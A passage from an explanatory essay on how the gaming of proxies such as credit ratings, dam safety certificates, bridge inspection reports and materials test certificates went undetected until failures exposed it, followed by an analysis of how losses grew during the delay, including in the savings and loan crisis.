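On the whole, the ratings contained useful information. Between 2001 and 2004, the cushions against losses became thicker for a given level of risk, which fits Moody's claim that it had become stricter as loans got riskier. But from early 2005 to mid-2007, loans kept getting riskier while the share of highly rated securities in each deal stayed flat. If this decline in standards counts as the gaming, the delay before the collapse exposed it was about two and a half years.

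Ashcraft and colleagues also found that deals with many low-doc loans did worse than their ratings implied, even compared with other risky deals. The pattern held for every year from 2001 on and was visible even in performance data that were public before the crisis, so anyone willing to analyze the data could have found the flaw without a collapse. The paper does not establish whether the agencies were lenient because of their fees or made mistakes, but standards slipped as new deals peaked, when leniency was most profitable.

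Benmelech and Dlugosz tested for rating shopping more directly. An issuer that has found one unusually generous agency has little reason to ask a second, so shopping should produce securities with a single, inflated rating. They took about 30,000 tranches that banks had packed into CDOs and checked which had lost their original rating by January 2008.

In the raw data the pattern is the opposite of what shopping would predict:

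| Number of agencies that rated the tranche | Share downgraded by January 2008 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 22% |

But these groups contained different kinds of securities from different years. After adjusting for both, Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded. For triple-A tranches the gap was 13.8 points, although in another version of the test it was 7.7 points and could have been due to chance. Tranches that only S&P had rated were the most likely to be downgraded.

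Shopping of this kind can't explain much of the collapse, because more than 80% of the tranches had two or three ratings. Of the 4,938 tranches that were downgraded, only 238 had a single rating. Even if shopping caused all of those downgrades, it would account for less than 5% of the total. Benmelech and Dlugosz point out that the threat of going elsewhere may have made all the agencies more lenient, which their comparison can't detect. They give at least as much weight to a flaw in the models, which underestimated how many borrowers would default at the same time.

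### What the triple-A securities actually lost

The downgrades suggest that most triple-A mortgage securities turned out to be bad investments. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, checked this by adding up investors' losses. They spent months downloading data on about 143,000 securities without a government guarantee, and followed the payments on those issued up to 2008 until the end of 2013.

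On average, the triple-A securities had lost 2.3% of their principal. The subprime ones, which had the worst reputation, had lost only 0.4%.

| Loans in the pool | Loss on all securities | Share of securities below triple-A | Loss on triple-A securities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prime | 3.0% | 5% | 1.3% |
| Alt-A | 10.9% | 9% | 6.5% |
| Subprime | 10.0% | 18% | 0.4% |

The third column, which follows from the amounts in the paper, probably explains most of this. Subprime and Alt-A pools lost about the same share of their value, but the subprime cushion was twice as thick. The agencies had expected subprime borrowers to default and had allowed for it fairly well. They had trusted Alt-A borrowers too much, and these were often the people who had not documented their income. (Ospina and Uhlig sorted the loans mainly by credit score, so their categories may not match the market's labels exactly.)

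A downgrade means that the agency now sees a higher risk, but a security can fall from triple-A to triple-B and still repay every dollar. About three quarters of the triple-A securities in the study lost little or nothing. The 83% and 2.3% figures also cover different years. The first is for securities from 2006, one of the worst years, while the second includes much older ones. Triple-A securities from 2006 to 2008 lost 4.8%, and the Alt-A securities among them lost 9.5%.

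Losses of 2.3% are still far too high for a triple-A rating. According to the Moody's table that Ospina and Uhlig use, a triple-A security should lose an average of 0.0055% over ten years. The actual losses were around 400 times as high, and even the subprime securities lost about 75 times as much as they should have. Ospina and Uhlig acknowledge that one might expect losses of this size from triple-B securities. When they write that triple-A securities "did ok", they mean compared with the usual story of the crisis.

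Investors in the lower tranches lost much more. Double-A securities lost 33% and triple-B securities 47%. Triple-B securities issued from 2006 to 2008 lost 71%.

Many CDOs consisted of these lower tranches. In the sample Benmelech and Dlugosz studied, an average of 70% of a CDO's assets were securities backed by home loans and another 19% were pieces of other CDOs. About three quarters came from 2005 and 2006. As in the worked example, subprime pools that lost 10% could leave their own triple-A tranches almost untouched and still ruin the triple-A tranches of a CDO built from their lower tranches.

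By February 2009, financial institutions around the world had written down $520 billion because of the crisis. CDOs of this kind accounted for $218 billion of that, or 42%, and ordinary home mortgage securities for $85 billion. Many of the banks had kept the top tranches of these CDOs for themselves, according to the FCIC, because they believed their own models. (A write-down lowers the value in a company's accounts and may reflect panic prices, so these sums are not directly comparable with the losses that Ospina and Uhlig measured.)

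Ospina and Uhlig left CDOs out because losses on them only redistribute the losses on the original mortgage securities. That is a good reason to exclude them when adding up total losses, but it means the results can't be used to defend the ratings on CDOs. Ospina and Uhlig agree that other studies found large losses on CDOs and that the agencies may have misjudged the risk.

### Bad ratings and bad luck

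The agencies argued in their defence that almost nobody had foreseen such a fall in house prices. Witt (2010), who had worked at Moody's, told the FCIC that the agency had missed the size of the housing bubble, as had nearly every other major participant in the market, and that people blamed the agencies far more than they deserved. Ospina and Uhlig's findings partly support this defence. They found that each additional percentage point of decline in house prices between 2006 and 2009 raised a security's losses by about half a percent of its principal. A security from 2006 would therefore have done worse than one from 2002 even if the agencies had been equally strict with both.

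But Ospina and Uhlig found that the later securities still did worse after they accounted for house prices, and they conclude that the agencies probably did lower their standards. Ashcraft and colleagues reached the same conclusion from the loans' risk at the time of rating, without relying on the crash. There is therefore strong evidence that standards slipped somewhat, but weaker evidence on how much of this was due to fees.

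The collapse gave a distorted picture of where the ratings had failed. Subprime triple-A securities became notorious, although they held up better than the Alt-A and prime ones. Panic caused some of the distortion. Ospina and Uhlig cite research showing that, during the crisis, the price of insuring triple-A subprime securities against losses implied more defaults than any reasonable forecast could justify. An investor who sold at those prices lost much more than one who waited for the homeowners' payments.

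## Falsified inspections and test certificates

Investigators looked closely at how inspectors and testers had been arriving at their results only after a dam burst in Brazil, a bridge fell in Italy and two rockets failed in the United States. One might expect inspections and test certificates to be harder to game than credit ratings. A rating is a forecast about thousands of strangers, so an agency that gets it wrong can plausibly blame the economy. An engineer who certifies a dam or a piece of aluminium can examine the thing itself, and the certificate usually depends on a number that either meets a limit or doesn't.

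### How a dam can turn to liquid

Iron mining leaves behind tailings, a wet mixture of finely ground rock and ore, which mining companies store behind dams. Dam I at the Córrego do Feijão mine, near Brumadinho in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, was partly made of tailings. Whenever the reservoir filled, the builders put a new bank on top of the tailings behind the previous one. By 2013 the dam was 86 metres high. The mining company Vale, which had bought the mine in 2001, stopped adding tailings in July 2016.

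Such material gets its strength mainly from friction between the grains, which depends on how hard they press against each other. Water in the gaps carries part of the weight above and so reduces the friction. Suppose the water carries 40 units of weight and the grains carry 60. If the friction equals half the load on the grains, it is 30. When disturbed, loose grains tend to pack closer together. The water can't escape quickly enough, so it carries more of the load. Once the water carries 90 units and the grains 10, the friction drops to 5, and the slope starts to flow like a heavy liquid. This is static liquefaction, which engineers call "static" because it can happen without an earthquake.

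Vale's lawyers hired a panel of engineers to find out why the dam failed. Robertson, de Melo and colleagues (2019), in *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure*, found that Dam I met all the conditions for liquefaction. The tailings were loose and mostly waterlogged, the slope was steep, and the high iron content made the material unusually heavy. The lowest bank had no internal drainage, so the water level near the foot of the dam stayed high even after 2016. Iron oxide had also bonded the grains together, making the tailings stiff and brittle, so they hardly deformed under load but could lose their strength very suddenly.

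### A factor of safety of 1.09

A dam's *factor of safety* is the strength of the material along the surface where it is most likely to slide, divided by the stress pushing it to slide. At 1, the dam is about to fail. Engineers calculate the factor for drained conditions, where water has time to escape, and for undrained conditions, where it doesn't. The undrained factor is the relevant one for liquefaction.

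The German certification company TÜV SÜD audited Dam I through a Brazilian subsidiary, which sent Vale a 126-page report on August 20, 2018. *English-Language Summary of the Last Safety Audit of the Failed Dam* (Emerman, 2019) reports that the auditors calculated an undrained factor of safety of 1.09, below the minimum of 1.5 recommended in the Canadian Dam Association's guidelines. The result was also well below the roughly 1.3 that engineers often accept for undrained conditions.

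A large margin is necessary because nobody knows the exact strength of a whole dam. Suppose, purely for illustration, that engineers' estimates of strength have a standard error of 10%:

| Calculated factor of safety | Overestimate of strength that hides a failing dam | Chance that the true factor is below 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.09 | 9% | 20% |
| 1.3 | 30% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 0.04% |

The auditors nevertheless concluded that the dam was stable against liquefaction, because 1.09 was above 1.05. Emerman explains that the 1.05 allowed only for errors in the method of calculation, which sometimes gives results slightly too high or too low, and not for errors in the data.

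The auditors themselves had found the data poor. Many water-pressure readings were missing, and some put the water above the surface of the dam. Workers had incorrectly installed the inclinometers, which measure movement inside the ground. Cows had damaged most of the drainage pipes, and some of the siphons meant to keep air out of the drains were upside down. Earlier audits had listed the maintenance problems, but Vale had not fixed them.

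In September 2018 a TÜV SÜD engineer and a geotechnical manager at Vale signed a declaration that the dam was stable, according to the labour inspectors' report, *Relatório de Análise de Acidente de Trabalho* (Superintendência Regional do Trabalho em Minas Gerais, 2019). The declaration was the proxy for stability, and it was cruder than the calculation behind it because dams with safety factors of 1.09 and 1.5 could both receive one.

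Someone can game a certificate like this without inventing a reading, by choosing a low threshold or favourable assumptions about the strength of the tailings. The complaint that victims' relatives filed in Germany alleges something similar. According to the case summary in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany (re role in Brumadinho dam collapse)*, TÜV SÜD's employees noticed that the dam did not reach the necessary factor and then switched to new, faulty methods of calculation instead of refusing to certify it. TÜV SÜD denies the allegations.

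### What Vale and TÜV SÜD knew

The dam had looked weak on paper for decades. When its builders raised it for the fourth time in the 1990s, they saw water seeping out of the face, and the designers called the conditions "very unfavorable". The designers of the sixth raising, in 2000, calculated factors of safety below the required level. In 2003 an external auditor recommended that Vale analyse the risk of static liquefaction, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Vale knew Brazil dam was unstable more than a decade before collapse*, which describes the findings of a committee of inquiry. Auditors also reported that the factor of safety was too low. (Some later calculations did come out as acceptable, partly because engineers made different assumptions about strength.)

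Vale tried to lower the water level in the dam but gave up before finishing. From July 2017 it had a proposal to pump the water out through vertical wells, but it chose to drill long horizontal drains into the slope. The drilling contractor told the labour inspectors that Vale wanted drains 120 metres long and that he had warned the company his crew could never drill that far. The longest drain reached 82 metres. On June 11, 2018, while the crew was drilling the fifteenth drain with pressurised water, water came out of the slope about 25 metres away. Vale stopped the work with fewer than half of the planned drains in place. Its manager received seven proposals for vertical drainage but told police that they had not reached him until early 2019. Vale had not chosen one by the time the dam burst.

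TÜV SÜD's employees were also worried. BBC's *Brazil dam* quotes an internal email of May 15, 2018, in which one wrote that the results "leave us in a very vulnerable position". Another email, sent on November 9, two months after the declaration, read "This dam has a liquefaction problem." The BBC also found some evidence that inspectors feared TÜV SÜD would lose contracts if they refused to certify the dam. Brazilian prosecutors allege that such pressure was deliberate policy at Vale. One of them told Agência Brasil (2020) that the company systematically pressed its auditors through retaliation and reward.

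If the prosecutors are right that the crime began in November 2017, the delay before the collapse was about 14 months, which is short compared with the dam's history. Most of the danger had built up through poor drainage and a steep design, long before the alleged conduct.

### A collapse with almost no visible warning

On January 23, 2019, TÜV SÜD inspected the dam again, together with engineers from Vale. The dam burst two days later, at 12:28 p.m. The slope broke up in less than ten seconds, and about three quarters of the stored tailings, 9.7 million cubic metres, flowed out within five minutes. The labour inspectors put the speed of the mud at about 80 kilometres an hour. Vale's offices and canteen were about a kilometre downstream, so at that speed the people there had about 45 seconds before the mud reached them. The collapse killed 270 people, 258 of them workers. Brazilian courts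 count 272 victims because two unborn babies also died (Pogust Goodhead, *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich*, 2026).

Vale monitored the dam with radar, survey markers, inclinometers and more than a hundred devices for measuring water pressure. Robertson and colleagues found that none of them had detected a significant change. Drone footage from a week before the collapse shows no sign of trouble. Satellite images analysed for the panel afterwards showed that the face of the dam had been sinking by less than 36 millimetres a year, which is normal for a dam that is slowly settling.

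Better instruments might therefore not have helped much, although TÜV SÜD had recommended a system that could detect very small movements. The clearest warning was the figure of 1.09, which both companies had. People in the canteen had no access to the calculation and could not see the danger themselves.

### How engineers established the cause

Two cameras filmed the collapse. The crest dropped, the lower slope bulged outwards, and material that had looked solid began to flow within seconds. Robertson and colleagues concluded from the footage that the tailings had liquefied.

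It was much harder to explain why the dam collapsed on that day. The panel went through the possible triggers. There had been no earthquake, and the nearest seismograph had recorded no blasting that day before the collapse. Water levels in the dam were steady or slowly falling. A crew was drilling a hole from the upper part of the dam at the time, but computer simulations suggested that this could not have brought down the whole slope.

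The two remaining explanations were creep and heavy rain. Laboratory tests showed that loose tailings creep, meaning they continue to deform very slowly under a constant load, and that a tiny deformation can be enough to break the bonds between the grains. Heavy rain in late 2018 had weakened the drier material above the water level. In the simulations, creep and rain together were enough to cause the collapse, but rain alone was not.

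The panel had very strong evidence for liquefaction. Its conclusion about the trigger depends much more on the simulations, and some people have not ruled out the drilling. Brasil de Fato describes a forensic report that criticised the use of drilling fluid in a dam that Vale and TÜV SÜD knew to be only marginally stable. But the panel and the forensic experts agree that the dam was close to failing. With a comfortable safety margin, it should have survived a wet season or a single borehole.

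### TÜV SÜD's defence and the courts

TÜV SÜD has maintained that its declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time (Knauth, 2026). The audit partly supports this. Reuters reporters who read it soon after the collapse found a statement that the dam met the minimum legal requirements for stability, along with warnings about cracked drainage channels and a series of recommendations (Insurance Journal, 2019).

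TÜV SÜD has also argued that a certificate can't cover what happens later. In its response to the disaster, it described the declaration as an account of the dam's condition when Vale received it. The company's report had advised against drilling, heavy machinery and detonations, and witnesses had told a Brazilian Senate inquiry that there were detonations near the dam on the day it burst.

The second argument seems weaker than the first. The panel found no blasting before the collapse, and the public would hardly call a dam stable if a drilling rig could destroy it. The legal argument may be correct, but it would mean the law allowed a company to certify a dam with almost no safety margin. The certificate would then have been a bad proxy even if the auditor was honest. Whether anyone also gamed it depends on why the auditors accepted 1.05, which courts in two countries are still considering.

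TRF6's *Linha do tempo 2026* (2026), a chronology by the federal appeals court in Minas Gerais, Brazil, records that hearings began on February 23, 2026, with 17 defendants facing charges of homicide and environmental crimes. They were Vale, TÜV SÜD, 11 people who had worked for Vale and 4 who had worked for TÜV SÜD. Agência Brasil (2026) reported that the hearings would last until May 2027, after which the judge may send the case to a jury. Agência Brasil (2026) also reported that in April 2026 Brazil's Superior Court of Justice reopened the case against Vale's former chief executive, which a lower court had dismissed for lack of evidence. Correio da Manhã (2026) reported that in June the Superior Court refused requests by engineers from both companies to halt their prosecution.

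In Munich, about 1,500 claimants are suing TÜV SÜD for around €600 million. They argue that the authorities would have evacuated people if the company had refused to certify the dam. The court started hearing engineers as witnesses on December 2, 2026. According to Knauth, the claimants' lawyer told reporters that Brazilian employees had presented their doubts about the dam to a German engineer, and that the decision to certify it followed immediately afterwards.

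Munich prosecutors have separately been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager since 2019 on suspicion of negligent homicide. They had not brought charges by December 1, 2026, according to *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a statement by ECCHR, a human rights organisation that supports the complaint. The time limit for prosecution expires in January 2029.

### The certificates of other dams

TÜV SÜD had also certified other dams for Vale. Two days after the collapse, its employees discussed three of them in an exchange that the BBC quotes. One told his boss not to worry, because the collapse had affected all three. He seems to have meant that nobody could check the work any more.

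On March 12, 2019, less than seven weeks after the collapse, the company stopped defending certificates for dams that were still standing. It wrote to Vale that its experts could not confirm the stability of any of nine dams, explaining that the calculations had used "optimistic choices of parameters".

The letter is strong evidence that the problem went beyond one unlucky judgement about Dam I. Until TÜV SÜD sent it, anyone relying on the certificates had no obvious reason to doubt the other dams. A dam can be sound even if its certificate is worthless, so engineers would have had to repeat the calculations to find out whether the nine dams were safe.

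### The Morandi bridge

The Morandi bridge in Genoa, which opened in 1967, had three towers with diagonal stays that held up the road. Its designer, Riccardo Morandi, had the steel cables inside the stays encased in concrete to keep them from rusting, but the concrete also kept inspectors from seeing them. On August 14, 2018, during a rainstorm, a 200-metre section around one of the towers, pier 9, fell 45 metres to the ground, killing 43 people.

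Holmberg (2026) reports in *Italy* that investigators later found that the stays of pier 9 had broken because of corrosion. The damage had probably been growing for many years, whereas the material at Brumadinho lost its strength within seconds. Prosecutors told the court that in five decades nobody had done even minimal work to reinforce these stays. Raffaele Caruso, a lawyer for the victims, argued that the other two towers had shown the same defect by 1993, and that in the next 25 years nobody had seriously asked whether the third had it too.

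Gianni Mion used to head a holding company that controlled the motorway operator, Autostrade per l'Italia. In 2023 he testified that managers at a meeting in 2010 had discussed a design defect that raised doubts about whether the bridge would stay up. He said that when he asked who certified its safety, someone replied that the company did so itself, and that he was worried but did nothing. He was recalling a conversation from 13 years earlier, but his account went against his interest in looking blameless.

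The defence blamed a flaw in the bridge's original design. Mion's account partly supports this, since he also described a design defect, but it suggests that senior people knew of the defect eight years before the collapse. A flawed design and poor maintenance can both cause the same failure, and an operator that suspects a flaw has more reason to inspect inside the concrete.

On July 16, 2026, the court convicted 32 people and gave them sentences of 23 months to 12 years. Giovanni Castellucci, Autostrade's former chief executive, received the longest. The others convicted included managers and engineers from SPEA, the Autostrade subsidiary that inspected its bridges, and former officials of the transport ministry. The court acquitted the remaining 25 defendants or found that the time limit for their charges had expired. This was a first-instance verdict and can still be appealed.

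As Holmberg describes the verdict, the court punished Castellucci for neglecting maintenance despite warnings, which is different from finding that inspectors had falsified the bridge's condition. Neglect alone would make the collapse an example of a known or knowable danger that nobody dealt with. The case would come closer to gaming if managers who doubted the bridge's safety used the company's own certificates to reassure others, as Mion's testimony might suggest.

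### False reports on other viaducts

The evidence of gaming is more direct for bridges that didn't fall. After the collapse, Genoa's prosecutors opened a separate inquiry into how Autostrade and SPEA inspected the rest of the network. In September 2019, 13 months after the disaster, a judge placed three people under house arrest and temporarily barred six others from their work. Investigators suspected staff of changing reports to make viaducts seem in better condition than they were, including the Pecetti viaduct near Genoa and the Paolillo viaduct in southern Italy.

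Investigators believed that some of this continued even after the Morandi bridge fell. If so, a disaster at their own company did not make everyone involved stop. That November, Autostrade closed a stretch of motorway so that engineers could check the Pecetti viaduct and the nearby Fado viaduct.

The Morandi bridge collapse gave prosecutors a reason to search an inspection company's files on other bridges. They would otherwise have had little reason to do so while those bridges were carrying traffic as usual. The viaduct reports don't explain why the Morandi bridge fell, and a softened report on the Pecetti viaduct doesn't prove that a report on pier 9 was false.

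### Sapa's aluminium and two lost satellites

Sapa Profiles, an American manufacturer, made aluminium extrusions, which are long pieces shaped by forcing metal through an opening. Customers who need a certain strength usually ask for a test in which a machine pulls a sample until it breaks, and the manufacturer certifies the result. Sapa employees altered results that missed the required values. According to NASA, the scheme lasted 19 years and involved thousands of false certifications for hundreds of customers.

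One customer was Orbital Sciences, which built the Taurus XL rocket. A shell called a fairing protects the satellite from the air during launch, and the rocket has to shed it on the way up because it is too heavy to carry into orbit. *Frangible joints* held the two halves of the fairing together. These are aluminium parts that a small explosive charge is supposed to crack open. The metal has to be strong enough to hold the fairing together, but if it stretches or resists more than the designers expected, the joint may not break completely.

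On February 24, 2009, a Taurus XL rocket took off with the Orbiting Carbon Observatory, a NASA satellite for measuring carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The fairing did not come off, and the satellite never reached orbit. Investigators identified several possible causes but couldn't determine which one was responsible. One possible cause was the hot-gas system that pushed the two halves of the fairing apart, so engineers replaced it with a cold-nitrogen system for the next launch.

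On March 4, 2011, another Taurus XL launched Glory, a climate research satellite, and its fairing also failed to separate. The redesign had eliminated one possible cause, but the rocket still had frangible joints made from Sapa's aluminium. NASA puts the combined loss from the two failures at more than $700 million.

NASA traced the failures to the aluminium after several more years of technical investigation, and its inspector general and the Department of Justice then became involved. The US government has excluded Sapa Profiles from federal contracts since September 30, 2015, more than six years after the first loss. NASA did not publish its conclusion until the spring of 2019, after the criminal case had become public. It named faulty materials from Sapa as the technical root cause of both failures. The company agreed to pay $46 million to the government and other customers, less than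 7% of NASA's figure for the two missions alone.

Sapa Profiles disputes NASA's position. It admitted certain facts in its plea agreement, and an affiliated company did so in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors put charges on hold if a company meets their conditions. Everything else in the civil settlement remains an allegation, and no court has found the company liable. The falsified tests are therefore well established, but the claim that they caused the loss of two satellites rests mainly on NASA's own investigation. NASA also has an interest in that conclusion, since the alternatives include a faulty design or poor oversight of its contractor. Still, the same type of failure happened twice, the second time after engineers had replaced another major part of the separation system, which makes the joints a more likely cause than they were after 2009.

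NASA's director for launch services, Jim Norman, said the agency does its own testing but can't retest every component, so it pays suppliers to test and certify some of them. The same is true of Sapa's other customers, who had bought parts with false certificates for many different uses. Most of these parts have presumably held because designers usually leave spare strength, so customers had no reason to question the certificates.

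### Why Genoa took a year and NASA took much longer

The Genoa collapse led investigators to the suspected false reports within 13 months. The first Taurus XL failure did not expose Sapa's false certificates, and the scheme continued for about six more years.

Part of the reason is that the Morandi bridge collapsed in the middle of a city, where experts could cut open the broken stays. The two Taurus XL rockets fell into the ocean with their fairings, so NASA's investigators had to work from flight data, records and tests of similar parts.

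Prosecutors in Genoa could also get to the documents much more directly, because the operator and the company that inspected its bridges belonged to the same group and were both obvious suspects from the first day. Sapa, by contrast, supplied the company that built the rocket, and its paperwork recorded the metal as having passed its tests. An engineer who trusts that paperwork will look for the fault elsewhere, perhaps in the gas system.

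But the biggest difference is probably that the prosecutors didn't need to know why the Morandi bridge had fallen. They could compare SPEA's reports on other viaducts with the viaducts themselves while the experts were still arguing about pier 9. TÜV SÜD's letter about the nine dams also came nine months before the panel published its explanation of the Brumadinho collapse. At NASA, the search for a technical cause exposed the fraud, and until that search reached the aluminium, nobody there had a particular reason to check Sapa's other certificates.

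## How losses grow during the delay, and which can be recovered

The $46 million that Sapa Profiles agreed to pay did not put either of NASA's lost satellites into orbit. People might still say that its customers had "recovered" part of their losses, because the word covers three different things:

- People *avoid* a loss when they stop it before it happens, for instance by closing a weak bridge to traffic.
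- They *undo* a loss when they restore the thing itself, for instance by replacing the bridge's corroded cables.
- They *compensate* a loss when they pay whoever suffered it, for instance the families of drivers who died when the bridge fell.

A loss is *recoverable* if people can still avoid or undo it when they discover the gaming. Compensation can matter enormously to the victims, but it moves the loss to whoever pays rather than undoing it. Undoing a loss also costs money. If a bridge needs new cables that cost $50 million, replacing them makes the bridge safe again, but the owner has still lost that money.

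The later a bridge's owner learns about the corrosion, the worse the options are. In the second year, the owner can dry out the cables and avoid most of the damage. In the fifteenth year, the owner has to replace them. After the collapse, the owner can only compensate the families and build a new bridge.

### Three ways a loss can grow

Some losses are complete on the first day. Suppose an embezzler takes $10 million from a company, spends it and never steals again. The company is $10 million poorer whether it finds out after one year or after nine.

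Other losses grow as more people rely on the proxy. Every diesel car that Volkswagen sold with the cheating software added to the pollution. When a family moves into the valley below a falsely certified dam, more people could die if the dam collapses.

Losses can also accelerate, usually because people in trouble take bigger risks to get out of it. The table compares the three patterns, starting from a loss of $10 million:

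| Years since the gaming began | Fixed at the start | Growing steadily with the number of people relying on the proxy | Doubling every three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| 3 | $10 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| 6 | $10 million | $30 million | $40 million |
| 9 | $10 million | $40 million | $80 million |
| 18 | $10 million | $70 million | $640 million |

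A loss that doubles every three years is eight times as large after nine years (2 × 2 × 2). Half of it arises in the last three, so discovering the gaming in year six would save $40 million. In year three, though, the steady loss and the doubling loss are the same size, and someone who estimated the damage then would have little idea how urgent the problem was. (The ACFE's figures, in which longer frauds cost far more, could fit either pattern.)

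### The bezzle

In *The Great Crash, 1929*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith pointed out that weeks, months or years can pass between an embezzlement and its discovery. During that time the thief has the money, and the victim feels as rich as before. Galbraith called the total undiscovered embezzlement at any moment the *bezzle*. It grows in good times, when people are trusting and money is plentiful, and shrinks in a depression, when auditors become strict.

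According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Why the Bezzle Matters to the Economy* (2021), the investor Charles Munger later extended the idea beyond theft to any asset whose market price temporarily exceeds what it will eventually earn. The article also applies the idea to wasteful construction. If a government spends $150 million on a railway that brings only $50 million in benefits, but keeps it on the books at cost, the country appears $100 million richer than it is.

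The bezzle does harm beyond the money already taken, because people make decisions based on what they think they own. Suppose a couple believe they have $1 million in a fund like Madoff's, so they retire at 58 instead of 65 and help their daughter buy a house. When the fund collapses seven years later, they learn that the gains on their statements never existed. Their real losses include the money they invested and the seven years of wages they would have earned if they had known the truth.

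Something similar happened to American homeowners before 2007. Mian and Sufi estimate in *House Prices, Home Equity-Based Borrowing, and the U.S. Household Leverage Crisis* that the average homeowner borrowed 25 to 30 cents for every dollar increase in home equity. At that rate, a family whose house rose from $200,000 to $260,000 would have borrowed another $15,000 to $18,000, and would still owe it if the price fell back to $200,000. Mian and Sufi find that this borrowing accounted for a significant share of the rise in defaults from 2006 to 2008.

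Companies that inflate their profits can waste resources in the same way. Kedia and Philippon argue that managers who want to hide poor results also have to hire and invest like successful companies, because outsiders can see both. Their companies therefore grow larger than their real business justifies, and one would expect them to cut jobs once the truth comes out. Correcting the accounts will not reverse the losses of workers who moved to another city for one of those jobs.

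### Savings and loans that were insolvent on paper and open for business

The American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s is the best-measured example of losses that grew during a delay. Savings and loan associations, or *thrifts*, took deposits and lent the money to homebuyers, usually for decades at a fixed interest rate. A government fund, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), insured the deposits.

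This business loses money when interest rates rise sharply, because a thrift has to pay its depositors more while its old mortgages keep paying the same. The yield on three-month government bills peaked at 16.3% in May 1981. Suppose a thrift holds a $100,000 loan that pays 7% a year and comes due in ten years. If new loans pay 12%, the old one would sell for only about $72,000. But thrifts' accounts still listed such a loan at $100,000, the amount originally lent.

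Regulators judged thrifts mainly by their *capital*, the amount by which assets exceed debts. Reported capital was a proxy for whether a thrift could repay its depositors. *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts* (DeGennaro and Thomson, 1992) reports that 996 of the 4,038 insured thrifts fell short of the capital standard at the end of 1979, even though the accounts ignored the drop in the value of their mortgages.

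In this case the regulators themselves held up the proxy. Thomson (1993), in *The Cost of Buying Time*, lists what they did:

- In November 1980 they lowered the required capital from about 5% of assets to about 4%, and in January 1982 to 3%.
- From November 1981 they let weak thrifts swap certificates for the insurance fund's promissory notes and count the result as capital.
- In July 1982 they let thrifts spread the cost of "goodwill" over 40 years.
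- In November 1982 they began to count "appraised equity capital", which let thrifts report increases in the value of their own premises.

The goodwill rule could make a loss look like a profit. Suppose a thrift takes over another that owes $100 million and has loans with a market value of $90 million. It records the $10 million difference as goodwill, an asset, and writes off $250,000 of it each year. If the loans are repaid in full, they will bring in $10 million more than their market value, and the rules allowed thrifts to book such gains over as little as five years, or $2 million a year. Taking over an insolvent competitor would then raise the buyer's reported profit by $1.75 million a year for five years. The premises rule also let thrifts report increases in the value of their buildings without reporting declines in the value of their mortgages.

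The regulators had reasons to wait. Interest rates might fall again, and the FSLIC lacked the money to close all the insolvent thrifts. DeGennaro and Thomson add that officials may have wanted to protect themselves and their political allies. People outside the agencies could see the problem, so this was not a case that only collapse exposed. In 1985 the economist Edward Kane published an estimate that the fund's hidden losses had exceeded $100 billion as early as 1982. Congress first authorised new money for the fund in 1987 and did not provide for a full cleanup until August 1989.

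### Why insolvent thrifts gambled

Deposit insurance gave the owners of an insolvent thrift a reason to take bad risks. Suppose a thrift owes its depositors $100 million and has assets worth $95 million. If the managers invest safely, the owners get nothing and the insurance fund eventually pays $5 million.

Suppose the managers instead make a bet with a 30% chance of gaining $10 million and a 70% chance of losing $10 million. The bet loses $4 million on average, but it is worth $1.5 million to the owners, who get $5 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The fund pays nothing if the bet succeeds and $15 million if it fails, so its expected cost rises from $5 million to $10.5 million. If the bet fails, the thrift needs to gain more than $15 million to become solvent, which gives the managers a reason to make a bigger bet.

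Depositors had little reason to object, because a 1980 law had raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000. That law and another in 1982 let thrifts move into new kinds of lending. According to Thomson, the thrifts that failed later in the decade more than doubled their assets between 1982 and 1985, and fraud accounted for only about 10% of the cost of the failures.

Insolvent thrifts also hurt sound ones. They offered high interest to attract deposits, and their competitors had to match it. In 1987, solvent thrifts in Texas, where many weak ones were still open, paid half a percentage point more for deposits than thrifts elsewhere. The extra interest pushed some barely solvent thrifts into insolvency.

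### What it cost to wait

DeGennaro and Thomson followed the 952 undercapitalised thrifts that had neither closed nor merged by the end of 1980. They estimated the market value of each thrift's assets and debts in December 1979 and concluded that the government could have dealt with all the insolvent ones in 1980 for $8.36 billion. By July 1992 it had closed 361 of them directly, at an estimated cost of $49.7 billion. The government could have invested that money until it was needed, and after adjusting for this, DeGennaro and Thomson put the later cost at $20.34 billion.

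The gap of about $12 billion depends on how long the old mortgages would have lasted. Under the assumptions least favourable to early action, the cost in 1980 would have been $14.71 billion and the gap would have been only $5.6 billion. But the later cost omits 103 thrifts that merged into others that then failed. Closing those merged thrifts cost about $12 billion in 1980 terms, and some of that surely belongs in the total.

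The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress, used a different starting point in a June 1991 memorandum. *Budget Office took pains in estimating bailout*, a letter in American Banker defending the study, says the study covered 1,130 thrifts that the government had closed since 1980 or expected to close in 1991. On average, they had been insolvent by their own accounts for 38 months. The CBO estimated that closing each thrift when it first became insolvent would have cost $61 billion in total, compared with $127 billion in the end.

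DeGennaro and Thomson object that this sample contains only thrifts that failed. Such a sample will always make waiting look like a mistake, because it leaves out the thrifts that recovered. The CBO did try to correct for those, which lowered its $66 billion estimate of the cost of waiting by only $1.5 billion. But it expected 70% of the survivors to fail eventually, which may have been too pessimistic. In June 1992, its director still expected the whole crisis to cost $215 billion, well above the final cost (Reischauer 1992).

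In *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab for the FSLIC*, Kane and Yu (1994) asked what it would have cost to deal with every insolvent thrift in each year from 1985 to 1989.

| Estimate | Thrifts covered | Cost of acting earlier | Cost after waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeGennaro and Thomson | 952 with too little capital at the end of 1979 | $8.4 billion in 1980 | $20.3 billion, in 1980 terms |
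| CBO | 1,130 that failed or were about to | $61 billion at first insolvency | $127 billion (both in 1990 dollars) |
| Kane and Yu | All that were insolvent at market values | $96 billion in 1985 | $132 billion in 1988 |

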